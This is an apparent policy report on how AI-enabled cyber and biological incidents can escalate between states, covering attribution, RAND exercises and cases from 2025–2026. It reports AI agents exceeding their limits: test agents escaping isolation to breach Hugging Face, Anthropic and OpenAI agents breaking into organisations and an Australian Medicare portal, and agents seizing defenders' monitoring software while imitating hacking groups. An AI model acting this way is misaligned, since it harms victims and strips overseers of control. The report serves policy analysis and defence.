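# Escalation after a cyber or biological incident involving AI

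## What an AI-enabled incident is and how one can escalate

An AI-enabled incident is a harmful cyber or biological event in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system materially helped a person or group, or itself took the harmful action. Examples include a break-in to a ministry's network by an intruder who depended on an AI system to get in, and a disease outbreak caused deliberately by someone who used one to solve a laboratory problem. Besides causing direct damage, such an incident can change what officials think their rivals, criminal groups or AI systems can do. Within days a government may respond with sanctions, border closures, cyber operations, a military alert or new rules for AI developers, and any of these can alarm another government.

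Several governments disclosed cyber incidents of this kind in the autumn of 2026. According to WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026), the European Commission detected an AI-assisted attack on 22 October and temporarily shut down several applications. On 30 November, Canada announced a breach of its online system for issuing export permits. The same day, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that AI tools had enabled an attack on his government's welfare and pensions department. These governments reported modest disruption, mostly services offline for some days, though Canada did not say whether the intruders had taken any data.

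### Adviser, tool and uncontrolled agent

An AI system acts as an adviser when it answers questions and a person does everything else. For example, *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a spring 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes North Korean hackers who used language models to research published software flaws and profile targets. A model that helps someone troubleshoot a laboratory protocol is also acting as an adviser.

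An AI system can be a tool under human direction, carrying out actions itself towards a goal that somebody set. In 2025 and 2026 a single operator used two commercial AI products, Claude Code and ChatGPT, to break into nine Mexican government agencies. The software automated reconnaissance across hundreds of servers and helped rework attack code faster, but the operator directed every stage, according to CSIS. Other tools need far less direction. Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026) names ARTEX, an open-source framework that runs attacks largely on its own and that intruders reportedly used against the European Commission.

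An uncontrolled agent is an AI system that acts in the world without authorisation from the people responsible for it. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, reported such a case in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). During AISI's own evaluations, agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people.

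An AI system that carries out an attack is a tool if a person authorised the attack, and an uncontrolled agent if no one did. A tool can still act autonomously, because a person can launch an attack and leave the software to finish it. Public statements can easily obscure this distinction. For example, Italy and Switzerland warned in November 2026 of autonomous AI-driven attacks on organisations in critical infrastructure, but the word "autonomous" described how the attacks ran and did not indicate who had ordered them.

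The word "materially" in the definition matters because attackers can use AI without gaining much from it, as when a hacker has a chatbot correct the grammar of a fraudulent email. CSIS cites a count by the security company CrowdStrike in which attacks by AI-using adversaries rose 89 percent from 2024 to 2025, but adds that most of them relied on existing methods. The better measure is uplift, which is how much more a person or group can do with AI than without it. In the Mexican case, the uplift was in speed and scale, which let one person do what would otherwise have taken more people or more time.

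### Escalation in intensity and in scope

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one party regards as significant. This definition follows RAND, an American research organisation, whose 2008 monograph *Dangerous Thresholds* tied escalation to crossing a line that at least one participant considers important. *Understanding Escalation* (Mazarr, Massicot and colleagues, 2025) keeps the definition and its corollary that escalation occurs only when at least one side believes the conflict has changed in kind. Because only one side needs to believe this, a government can escalate without noticing.

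A conflict escalates in intensity when the acts become more severe, and in scope when it spreads to new places, aims or domains. HCSS, a Dutch centre for strategic studies, calls these vertical and horizontal escalation. A domain is a field in which a state can act, such as diplomacy, cyber operations, military force, trade, public health or the regulation of AI. Suppose hackers steal files from a government. The government would raise the intensity by wiping the hackers' servers, and widen the scope by banning computer chip exports to the country it suspects. Its ministers may think the export ban is milder than wiping the servers, while the country that loses its supply of chips may think the ban is harsher.

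RAND distinguishes three ways in which escalation comes about, and a constructed example fits each.

- Deliberate escalation is a knowing step up, taken to gain an advantage, avoid defeat or send a signal. A state disables a rival's port computers and announces that power stations will be next.
- Inadvertent escalation comes from a deliberate act whose author did not expect the other side to see it as escalatory. A health ministry closes the border to travellers from the country where an outbreak began, and that country's leaders take the closure as an accusation of having caused it.
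- Accidental escalation comes from an act that the responsible leaders did not order or intend. A military cyber unit sets an AI agent to map one foreign network, and the agent breaks into a hospital's.

RAND recommends deterrence against deliberate escalation, clear statements of what each side would regard as serious against inadvertent escalation, and training, rules and firm command against accidental escalation. Its example of a clear statement is the warning to Saddam Hussein before the first Gulf War that he would be punished for using chemical weapons. In practice, the three kinds are hard to tell apart because they differ in what the escalating side intended, which the other side cannot observe. People inside the hospital in the last example would see the same thing whether a general chose it as a target or an agent strayed into it.

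### From the event to the other side's reading of the response

An incident leads to escalation through a chain of steps. Officials interpret the event, their interpretation changes their assessment of the threat, and the government responds based on the new assessment. The other side then interprets that response as a new event, and the chain can begin again.

Interpreting an incident includes attribution, which means judging who carried it out and who is responsible for it. Once officials have revised their assessment, they must also decide whether the incident crossed a threshold, meaning a level of harm or type of act beyond which a state's legal position, policy or likely response changes. Before answering either question, officials can take no-regret measures, which are responses worth taking whoever caused the incident.

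The events of November 2026 followed part of this chain. Canadian officials concluded that intruders had probably used AI-enabled tools, but they named no attacker and did not link the activity to the attacks in Britain or on the Commission. They patched systems, took the permit service offline until 28 November, and began contacting its users. These measures made sense whoever was responsible. Burnham went further, speaking of a "tipping point", as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported, and promising to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, welcomed the plan. Attacks on computer networks were therefore already influencing diplomacy over AI before Canada had told the public who was behind its own breach. None of these steps involved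 accusing a foreign state, so no government had an accusation to answer.

A measured response can go wrong at the last step, when the other side interprets it. Mazarr and colleagues list fifteen factors that raise the risk of a policy causing escalation, four of which concern how severe a threat the rival perceives. They intend the list to aid judgement, not to predict outcomes. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) identifies perceptions of threat among great powers and shortened time for decisions as two of the recurring drivers across the routes from smaller conflicts to catastrophe. The two make each other worse, since officials with less time check fewer alternative explanations. HCSS observes that once a crisis has begun, not losing becomes a goal in itself, even where the original stakes were small.

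The most serious misreadings involve nuclear forces. When nuclear and other systems share networks, sensors or sites, which is called entanglement, an attack on one can look like an attack on the other. Entanglement threatens crisis stability, in which neither side in a crisis gains, or thinks it gains, by striking first.

### Why cyber and biological incidents belong together, and where they part

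After a cyber or biological incident, a government may have to act before it knows who is responsible. A natural outbreak, a laboratory accident and an attack can look alike in the first days, and a cyber intruder can route an operation through other people's machines. AI makes attribution harder because, as CSIS points out, it makes code more uniform and removes the linguistic habits that analysts use to recognise an author. The victims of both kinds of incident are largely civilians. After a cyberattack in late November 2026, Czechia took its public administration portals and electronic identity service offline, which affected people who needed documents.

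Private firms hold much of the evidence. In November 2025, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, disclosed an espionage campaign in which an AI agent carried out most of the operation. Microsoft connected ARTEX to hackers linked to China and North Korea. In a biological case, investigators might need an AI developer's records of conversations and a DNA manufacturer's records of orders. A government trying to establish the facts must therefore get them from companies, some of which are foreign and some of which have reason to fear liability.

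The differences begin with speed. CSIS reports that attackers start scanning for a newly announced software flaw within minutes. Infected people, by contrast, may feel well for days, so that the release of a pathogen can lie some way in the past when doctors recognise the first cases. Reversibility differs too. Canada had its permit system back within three days of learning of the breach, whereas nobody can restore the victims of an epidemic from a backup. (A cyberattack on a hospital can also kill, so the contrast is one of degree.)

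The difference between cyber and biological incidents that matters most for escalation is how they spread. Malicious code can spread only to vulnerable machines, which defenders can disconnect or repair. A pathogen spreads between people and across borders, perhaps back into the country of whoever released it. To control an outbreak, a government needs case data and samples from other countries, possibly including the one it suspects of the release. If it accuses a country too early, it may lose their cooperation while the disease is still spreading.

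### What AI systems could do in late 2026

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, made by the American company OpenAI, broke through in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 to obtain the administrator's credentials for the research systems, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, cites a February estimate that the length of cyber task a model could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and reports that two newer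 models had already beaten that trend.

The test left out obstacles that real attackers face. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders watched the network, and a wrongly configured router let the models start closer to their goal than intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. Yet he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports his observation that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones.

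Developers also publish risk levels for their own models. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported that OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cyber and High for biology and chemistry. OpenAI rates a model Critical for cyber if it can either find unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human intervention, or devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. The rating is the company's judgement of what its model could do, and outside tests suggest that the model's abilities have limits. The security firm Irregular found that GPT-6.2 Astra could exploit unknown flaws in widely used systems, but the model solved none of the firm's fifteen hardest challenges and did not breach any fully protected target.

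The newest AI models know a great deal about biology, but the latest release was not a large advance. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the model a score of about 61 percent on a test of practical virology, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6 percent. That was about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra, but the newer model did worse on a test of molecular biology. The scores exclude questions that the model refused, so they overstate what an ordinary user would get. Correct answers are also not enough to produce a working pathogen. Kempkey and colleagues expect AI to make terrorist attacks more frequent and more often successful, but they consider greater severity only a realistic possibility, because physical barriers to carrying out an attack remain.

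Safeguards work only on models that a developer still controls. The developer of an open-weight model cannot withdraw it or control its use, because its parameters are published. Haigh, citing AISI, estimated that such models were four to six months behind the leading ones and expected some to have cyber abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. In the spring of 2026, CSIS judged that autonomous attacks remained "largely aspirational", but that already looks dated after the ARTEX campaign. Its other claim, that AI mainly makes known methods faster and cheaper, has held up better. Canada's government said much the same of the intrusions it found in November.

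### What each kind of evidence can bear

Only past cases show what governments did when the stakes were real. *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022) cites a data set of 482 crises between 1918 and 2016. But those crises came before AI-enabled incidents, and nobody can rerun a crisis with one fact changed to see what caused the outcome. The AI-enabled cases of 2025 and 2026 are few, and governments have published only part of what they know about them.

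A table-top exercise is a discussion in which participants take official roles and decide how to respond to an invented crisis. It can show how officials reason, which facts they ask for first, and where nobody is sure who has the authority to act, but not how often a real government would make the same choice. Letchford and colleagues note that organisers almost never repeat a game with the same scenario and starting conditions, that the players are usually alike, and that umpires decide the consequences of each move. The organisers also write the crisis, and participants would have little to discuss if it died down quickly. A team's decision to retaliate is therefore a single observation that the script may have produced.

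Experiments provide the repetition that exercises lack. Researchers randomly assign people to different versions of a story or game and compare the average reactions. Because the assignment is random, they can conclude that the changed detail caused the difference. But a cabinet may not react as the average respondent does, particularly when the respondent has spent only a few minutes on a written scenario. SIGNAL, a game built by Letchford and colleagues, partly addresses this problem by immersing players for longer in a conflict between three fictional countries. Thousands of people have played it, but its designers concede that it lacks battlefield realism and the exchanges with professional policymakers that a good exercise offers.

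Formal models show what follows from a set of assumptions. Kempkey and colleagues model the danger that smaller conflicts grow into a war between great powers as the product of four terms: the rate of such conflicts, the share that draw in great powers, the share of those that come under pressure to escalate, and the share of those in which efforts to de-escalate fail. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the third term is 20 percent and the fourth is 10 percent. If shorter decision times raise the third to 30 percent, the danger rises by half. If they also raise the fourth to 20 percent, the danger triples, since 0.3 × 0.2 is three times 0.2 × 0.1. The multiplication shows why a cause that raises two terms matters, but it cannot show that shorter decision times raise either one. Kempkey and colleagues put no numbers into their model, and they caution that their judgements concern the direction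 of a change and not its size.

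## Establishing what happened: accident, crime, state attack or uncontrolled agent

The first reports of an incident usually describe the damage, such as missing files, stopped pumps or patients with an unusual fever, but not its cause. The government team therefore starts by listing every explanation that fits the reports and working out which facts would distinguish them, before it weighs the evidence against particular suspects. A government that skips this step may punish a rival for an accident, or treat an attack as an accident and stay exposed to the next attack.

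### The explanations and the facts that separate them

A cyber incident has four main explanations. A state may have ordered it for espionage or sabotage. Criminals may have carried it out for money. A test may have gone wrong, for example because a company set an AI system to attack a practice network and left real networks within its reach. Or an uncontrolled agent may have gone beyond the task people gave it. The last two overlap, since an agent can break out of a test. Investigators then need to establish whether people made a mistake in the set-up or the agent got around the limits they had set, because a badly designed test normally ends when somebody switches it off, but an agent that has defeated one set of controls may defeat others.

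A disease outbreak may be natural, or it may come from a laboratory accident or a deliberate release. A natural outbreak is not an AI-enabled incident, but investigators have to consider that possibility until the evidence rules it out. AI could have contributed to either of the other two, for instance by helping someone make a virus that then escaped by mistake.

| Explanation | What investigators would expect to find | Who holds the evidence | How soon, roughly |
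|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber: state operation | Targets of political or military value; efforts to stay hidden and keep access; no demand for money | The victim; intelligence agencies at home and in allied countries | Network logs in days; intelligence in weeks or months, if ever |
| Cyber: crime | A ransom demand, or stolen data on sale | The victim; police; banks and cryptocurrency exchanges | A demand in days; a trail of payments in weeks |
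| Cyber: test that went wrong | Activity that starts and stops with a test; targets that resemble the practice ones | The company that ran the test | Hours if the company is watching; months if it is not |
| Cyber: uncontrolled agent | Actions that make sense only to someone who knows the agent's task; activity that may outlast the test | The AI developer or other operator; cloud providers | About a week in one case of 2026, twelve weeks in another |
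| Biology: natural outbreak | Early cases linked to animals, food or a region where the disease occurs | Doctors, vets and public health laboratories | Interviews with patients in days; an animal source in months or years |
| Biology: laboratory accident | Early cases among laboratory staff or neighbours; a match with a strain kept there | The laboratory and its government | Days if they cooperate; years if they do not |
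| Biology: deliberate release | Cases in unconnected places at once; an unexpected route of infection; suspicious purchases | Police and intelligence agencies; DNA manufacturers; AI developers | The pathogen's genetic sequence in days; company records in weeks |

A clue helps establish the cause of an incident only if it is more likely under some explanations than others. Tracing an intrusion to a rented server abroad reveals little, because spies and criminals both rent servers and an AI agent may send its traffic through outside services. The absence of a ransom demand is slightly more useful because it makes crime less likely, but it doesn't help distinguish a state operation from a failed AI test. The most useful clue would be a developer's record of a test that matches the intrusion minute by minute, since such a match would be very unlikely under the other explanations.

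Some culprits also make an incident look as if it had a different cause. A state can leave a ransom note, and someone who releases a pathogen can choose a region where the disease already occurs. The team should therefore lower its confidence in an explanation when one clue counts against it, but discard it only when several independent clues do.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, a RAND table-top exercise that explored what happens when senior officials must advise a president before they know the cause of an incident. RAND ran the exercise four times over two months from the spring of 2025 and designed each run to take two hours. Participants played members of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, where cabinet-level officials discuss a crisis, and a facilitator played the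 national security adviser.

In the first turn, participants learned that a huge cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. The attacker was unknown. Participants had to discuss the likely culprit, recommend a response and suggest how to prevent further attacks.

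The second turn was set a week later. Participants received confirmation that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun to take control of factories, and nobody knew their motives. Participants reviewed their first recommendations and decided what to do next.

All four groups debated who was responsible, and their preferred response depended on the answer. If China had launched the attack, participants considered it an act of war that called for an assertive response to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If the cause was an uncontrolled agent, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks before the agent could spread.

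Participants thought these responses were incompatible. To contain an agent jointly, each government would have to tell the other which of its systems were compromised, which an enemy preparing an attack would want to know. China would be very unlikely to share this while American forces were mobilising near Taiwan. Cooperation would be even harder if a government mobilised in the first week and learned in the second that an agent was responsible, because it would then have to ask for help from the country it had just threatened.

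Participants' fear of another attack weighed against the obvious answer of waiting for better evidence. Smith and colleagues report that uncertainty about further attacks inclined participants towards more aggressive responses and towards preventive action that was itself disruptive. This is dangerous because the fear of a second attack is greatest in the first days, when officials know least about the first one.

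In the second turn, every group wanted to strike back at the agents but was unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronic equipment over a wide area. They also wanted a way to tell whether an agent had attacked by accident or by design, and a confidential channel to China set up before the crisis.

Four small groups cannot show how often a real cabinet would blame China. The exercises had 50 participants, of whom 17 were current or former government officials. Only one of the twelve people in the third run was an official, while all eleven in the fourth were. RAND also changed the scenario and the options slightly between runs. It designed the scenario around a loss of control over AI and chose many participants for their interest in the subject. All the participants advised the American side, so the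 exercises could not test how China would interpret the American response.

The conflict between the responses is a more reliable finding because it depends on what each response requires, not on how many people chose it. The confirmation after one week, however, was scripted for convenience. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), a later report in the same series, describes a biological exercise that RAND has since run ten times with 119 participants. In that scenario, the accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a global pandemic.

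### Measures worth taking under every explanation

Participants in the Robot Insurgency exercises also looked for no-regret measures and identified three:

- strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and of military assets such as command and communications systems;
- isolating data centres that the attacker may have compromised;
- preparing plans to neutralise robots, drones and autonomous vehicles that could become dangerous.

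A no-regret measure is one whose benefits outweigh its harms under every explanation on the list. It can still do serious harm. Isolating a data centre cuts off its customers, which may include a hospital. Other governments may interpret sudden work on military communications as preparation for war, so a government also has to consider how a measure will look from outside. Closing a vulnerable website for a few days usually qualifies, because it keeps out the intruder whether that is a spy, a thief or an uncontrolled agent. Expelling a country's diplomats doesn't qualify, because it would do more harm than good if no state was involved.

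Participants also doubted that the United States could shut down every connected machine, and they worried about the social and economic effects of emergency measures. They asked instead for ways to shut down only the riskiest systems, which required knowing which systems those were and having a working relationship with the companies that owned them.

Responders should preserve evidence, which repairs can easily destroy. Technicians who wipe a compromised server to restore service may erase the only record of what the intruder did, so they should first copy the logs and the machine's memory. In an outbreak, the equivalent is to keep samples from the earliest patients and record where they had been, while doctors isolate and treat them. A government can also, without accusing anyone, ask every large AI developer to search its records for a test that matches the incident.

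### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

Uncontrolled agents became a practical concern in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two models, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. In its technical report, OpenAI calls the agents' actions an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the test.

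The agents tried to leave the test environment around 9 July and were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, according to The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. OpenAI did not notice until after Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and the FBI had received an alert. The two companies first discussed it on or around 20 July, and OpenAI told the public the next day. (OpenAI said that this account contained several inaccuracies but did not specify them.)

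OpenAI discovered its responsibility almost by chance. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the sequence from a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel certain login credentials, but Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them. Neither company could have established the cause alone, because until that conversation Hugging Face had evidence of an intrusion but did not know who was responsible, while OpenAI had evidence of misbehaving agents but did not know that Hugging Face was a victim.

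Other developers have had similar incidents. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The organisations were not publicly named. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* reports that Google's Gemini, a consumer product, hacked several systems by guessing login details. Because agents from three companies have entered systems without permission, a team facing an unexplained intrusion should consider a developer's mistake as a possible cause from the first day.

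### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. The agent's task was to research public spending on medicines for skin conditions. It entered a non-public part of the site, ran commands, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics (IT-Online, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, 2026). It also wrote files to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's medical records.

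The news took three months to reach the prime minister. Most of the dates come from government emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament on 23 November, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* arranges in order:

- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion, which it found while reviewing old tests after the Hugging Face incident.
- On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public.
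- On 11 September, almost 36 hours later, the agency's staff saw the message during their daily check of the inbox.
- On 15 September, they confirmed the vulnerability, informed the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which is the country's cyber intelligence agency, and took the website offline.
- On 19 September, the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident.
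- On 24 September, Australian time, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced it in New York.

OpenAI emailed the Australian government 84 days after the intrusion. It said it waited after the discovery in August because it needed to validate and investigate the facts, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. But when its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October, he said "it is better to inform, even with partial information", as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). On the government's side, Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, admitted that staff checked the inbox only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes.

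Nobody in Australia is known to have blamed another country during those weeks, but it is easy to imagine someone doing so. Suppose an analyst at Services Australia had found traces of the intrusion in early July. She would have seen an unknown party run commands on a government server, copy credentials and leave files behind, all of which a spy might do to prepare a deeper intrusion. Colleagues elsewhere could have told her that someone had tried to get past access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and had used an exposed access key to query a health reporting system in Victoria. Attempts on several health bodies in the same month, with no ransom demand, would have looked like a foreign intelligence service mapping the health system.

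Her best alternative would have been to ask the AI developers. But in early July, OpenAI might have truthfully said it knew of nothing, because it had not yet reviewed its June tests. A developer's denial is therefore weak evidence until the developer has searched the relevant records. If Australia had also been in a dispute with China that month, the ministers might have blamed China and expelled diplomats or approved a retaliatory cyber operation before OpenAI emailed them in September about its tests.

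The real case also shows that "crime" is a less clear category than it seems. Australian ministers asked whether OpenAI had broken the law. In November, police told parliament that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The article also says that the agent had broken no current law. A team that asks only whether an intrusion was criminal may therefore learn little about what caused it.

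### Sverdlovsk, where a state concealed an accident

In both OpenAI cases the responsible party eventually came forward. The Soviet Union did not do so after an anthrax outbreak in April 1979 killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which was plausible because anthrax occurs naturally in livestock and can spread to people. American intelligence agencies suspected an accident at a military laboratory in the city, and the United States raised the matter publicly in 1980.

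The two explanations implied different patterns of illness. Eating contaminated meat would have caused anthrax of the gut, with cases wherever the meat was sold, while breathing in spores would have caused anthrax in the chest, with cases downwind of the source. But the Soviet authorities controlled the evidence, and the KGB, the security service, confiscated hospital records, so outside experts had to judge the official account largely on its plausibility. Matthew Meselson, an American biologist who investigated the outbreak in the 1980s, at first found the meat explanation credible.

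Outsiders could not test explanations of the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk until the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged that the military had been responsible. Two local pathologists had kept tissue samples and notes, which showed that victims had inhaled the spores. Meselson and colleagues then interviewed families and mapped where the victims had been in the days before they fell ill. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) showed that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military laboratory. Animals had died of anthrax in villages farther along the same line. The strip matched the wind direction on 2 April 1979, and the researchers concluded that spores had escaped from the laboratory that day.

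Concealment is therefore poor evidence of an attack. The Soviet government lied about an accident that had killed its own citizens because the truth would have exposed a weapons programme banned by the Biological Weapons Convention, which it had signed. Foreign governments were right to distrust the official story, but they would have been wrong to conclude that anyone had released the spores on purpose. If a similar outbreak had crossed a border, the neighbouring country would have seen a deadly disease, a military laboratory and a government that was obviously lying, all of which fit an attack about as well as an accident. Patients' addresses and weather records would have helped to locate the source, but they could not have shown whether someone had opened a valve deliberately.

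### Signs of premature closure

Premature closure means settling on an explanation before the evidence distinguishes it from the alternatives. People inside a team rarely notice it, because by then the favoured explanation feels like a fact. It does have some outward signs, and several appear in the Australian documents.

A provisional statement can start to sound more certain as people repeat it. OpenAI wrote on 10 September that it had "no evidence" that its model had accessed credentials. Eight days later, officials repeated this assurance to ministers in a briefing that called the incident "low impact", while technicians were still checking the logs to see whether OpenAI's description was complete. OpenAI's fuller account, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, said that the model had retrieved credentials. Similarly, Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks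 Medicare web portal* reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, at first described the agents' contacts with three other public bodies as "entirely normal". Days later, OpenAI disclosed the attempts to get past access controls and the use of the exposed key. Anyone reporting "no evidence" should always say who looked, where they looked and what they have yet to check.

Another warning sign is that everyone handling an incident has the same speciality. Services Australia treated the email as a report of a software flaw and gave it to its cybersecurity staff, who competently found the flaw and closed the website. But when an adviser asked on 19 September whether the AI Safety Institute was involved, the agency's security chief replied that it was not, because the agency had worked on verification and repair first. The people best placed to ask what else the agent had done were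 therefore absent for nine days. The same thing can happen in an outbreak if only doctors, or only intelligence officers, are involved.

Another sign is reliance on a single source that has something to lose. Australia depended on OpenAI for its first account of the intrusion, as foreign experts had depended on Soviet officials for data on Sverdlovsk. Even an honest source may have incomplete records, as OpenAI did. The team should check which parts of the account it can confirm from evidence the source does not control, such as the victim's own logs.

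The clearest sign that a team has stopped investigating is that nobody can name a finding that would change their mind. A team can check for this by recording, next to each explanation, one fact that would count heavily against it and the date by which someone should know whether that fact is true. Ministers who want to act before that date can see which explanations remain open and choose a response they could still defend if the favoured explanation proved wrong. If the date passes and no one has looked for the fact, the team has probably stopped investigating.

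## Judging who is responsible when the evidence is uncertain

Once a team has established that an incident was an attack, it still has to decide whom to hold responsible. Attribution covers three questions that officials often treat as one: which machine or laboratory the harm came from, which people used it, and which government, if any, is responsible for those people. Each question needs its own evidence, and a firm answer to one can leave the others unanswered.

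### From a machine to a government

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) similarly distinguishes, for cyber operations by AI systems, between the state whose system acted, the party that deployed the system and the person who commanded the deployment. It warns that a finding at one level does not establish the next. It also cites the Tallinn Manual 2.0, in which international lawyers set out how existing law applies to cyber operations. Under the manual, a state is responsible for what its organs, such as its army or intelligence service, do. But the manual regards the mere fact that an operation came from government computers as "usually insufficient evidence", since somebody else may have taken over the computers.

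Confidence falls with each step in tracing an attack from a server to a government. Suppose, with invented numbers, that investigators are 90 percent sure that a certain hacking group controlled the server behind an attack. If it did, they are 80 percent sure that the group works for a foreign intelligence service, and if that is also true, 80 percent sure that the government ordered this attack. The chance that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 58 percent. A minister who hears only the first figure will think the case against the foreign government is much stronger than it is.

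Hugging Face faced this gap in July 2026, before OpenAI came forward. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a log of more than 17,000 events and concludes that an autonomous agent ran the intrusion from end to end. But the company did not know which AI model powered the agent, or even whether it was a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, thought the result would have been "an international crisis" if the model had belonged to a Chinese company instead of OpenAI. Even then, tracing the agent to the company would not have shown that the Chinese government had ordered the intrusion.

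### Evidence about cyberattacks

Infrastructure evidence includes the servers, accounts and payments behind an attack, and it mostly helps to identify the machines used. If an AI agent carried out the attack, the company that hosts the model may also have a record of it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) points out that the victim sees what the agent did without knowing whose account it ran on, while the hosting company can see the account but not the damage.

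Chocron and colleagues propose planting a marker. An authorised body, such as the police, puts distinctive content where the agent will read it, then asks the hosting company to search its logs for that content within a narrow period. They report near-perfect detection with simple markers, such as an odd reference code, when the operator does not try to evade them. A malicious operator might rewrite everything before the agent reads it, so they also developed markers made of information that the agent needs for its task, which the operator cannot remove without spoiling the task. The method works only if the agent is still reading new material and the hosting company cooperates honestly. It does not cover attackers who run models on their own computers, as a capable intelligence service probably could.

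To help identify attackers, analysts compare the code and methods in an attack with those of known groups, many of which appear in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. Attackers have long known this and plant false clues. ITPro's *False flags making it harder to find root of cybercrime* describes how they change the timestamps that would reveal their working hours and mix languages in their code.

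Intelligence, such as an intercepted message or a report from an informant, is often the only evidence that can show a government gave an order. But publishing it may expose the source. If the accusing government withholds it, allies may have to take the accusation on trust, and the accused government can dismiss it.

Widely available AI tools weaken evidence based on the tools an attacker used more than they weaken other kinds of evidence. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) instructed agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 to imitate five hacking groups linked to Russia, China and North Korea, using instructions drawn from the groups' public ATT&CK pages. The agents then attacked two simulated networks defended by other AI agents. In all ten experiments on a company network, the attackers broke in, and between 55 and 80 percent of the techniques they used matched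 the profile of the group they were imitating. In all ten experiments on a better protected military network, the defenders held them off or reached a stalemate.

Balassone and colleagues conclude that the imitations could plausibly pass for the real groups, but the experiments do not quite show this. The agents received the profile in advance, groups share many techniques, and an experienced analyst would examine more than a matching list of techniques. Several of the researchers also work for the company that builds the agents. It may matter more that in eight of the ten successful attacks, the agents took over the defenders' own monitoring software and used it to control the network, which none of the five profiles included. If different attackers use the same AI model, their attacks may start to look alike without anyone trying to deceive.

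In *Do Security Blogs Enable Vibe-Coded Cybercrime?*, Flores, Huq and colleagues at the security company Trend Micro gave an AI coding tool the company's published report on a spying group called Earth Alux and asked it to recreate the group's software. The result resembled the original as far as the report had described it, but it needed an expert to make it work. They think such copies will mislead analysts who rely only on techniques and technical traces. They recommend giving more weight to the attacker's aims and choice of targets, which are harder to fake.

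The skill shown in an attack is also becoming a weaker clue to who carried it out. Analysts used to reason that only a state could carry out a sufficiently complex attack, but CSIS finds that AI most helps moderately resourced groups, which include criminals.

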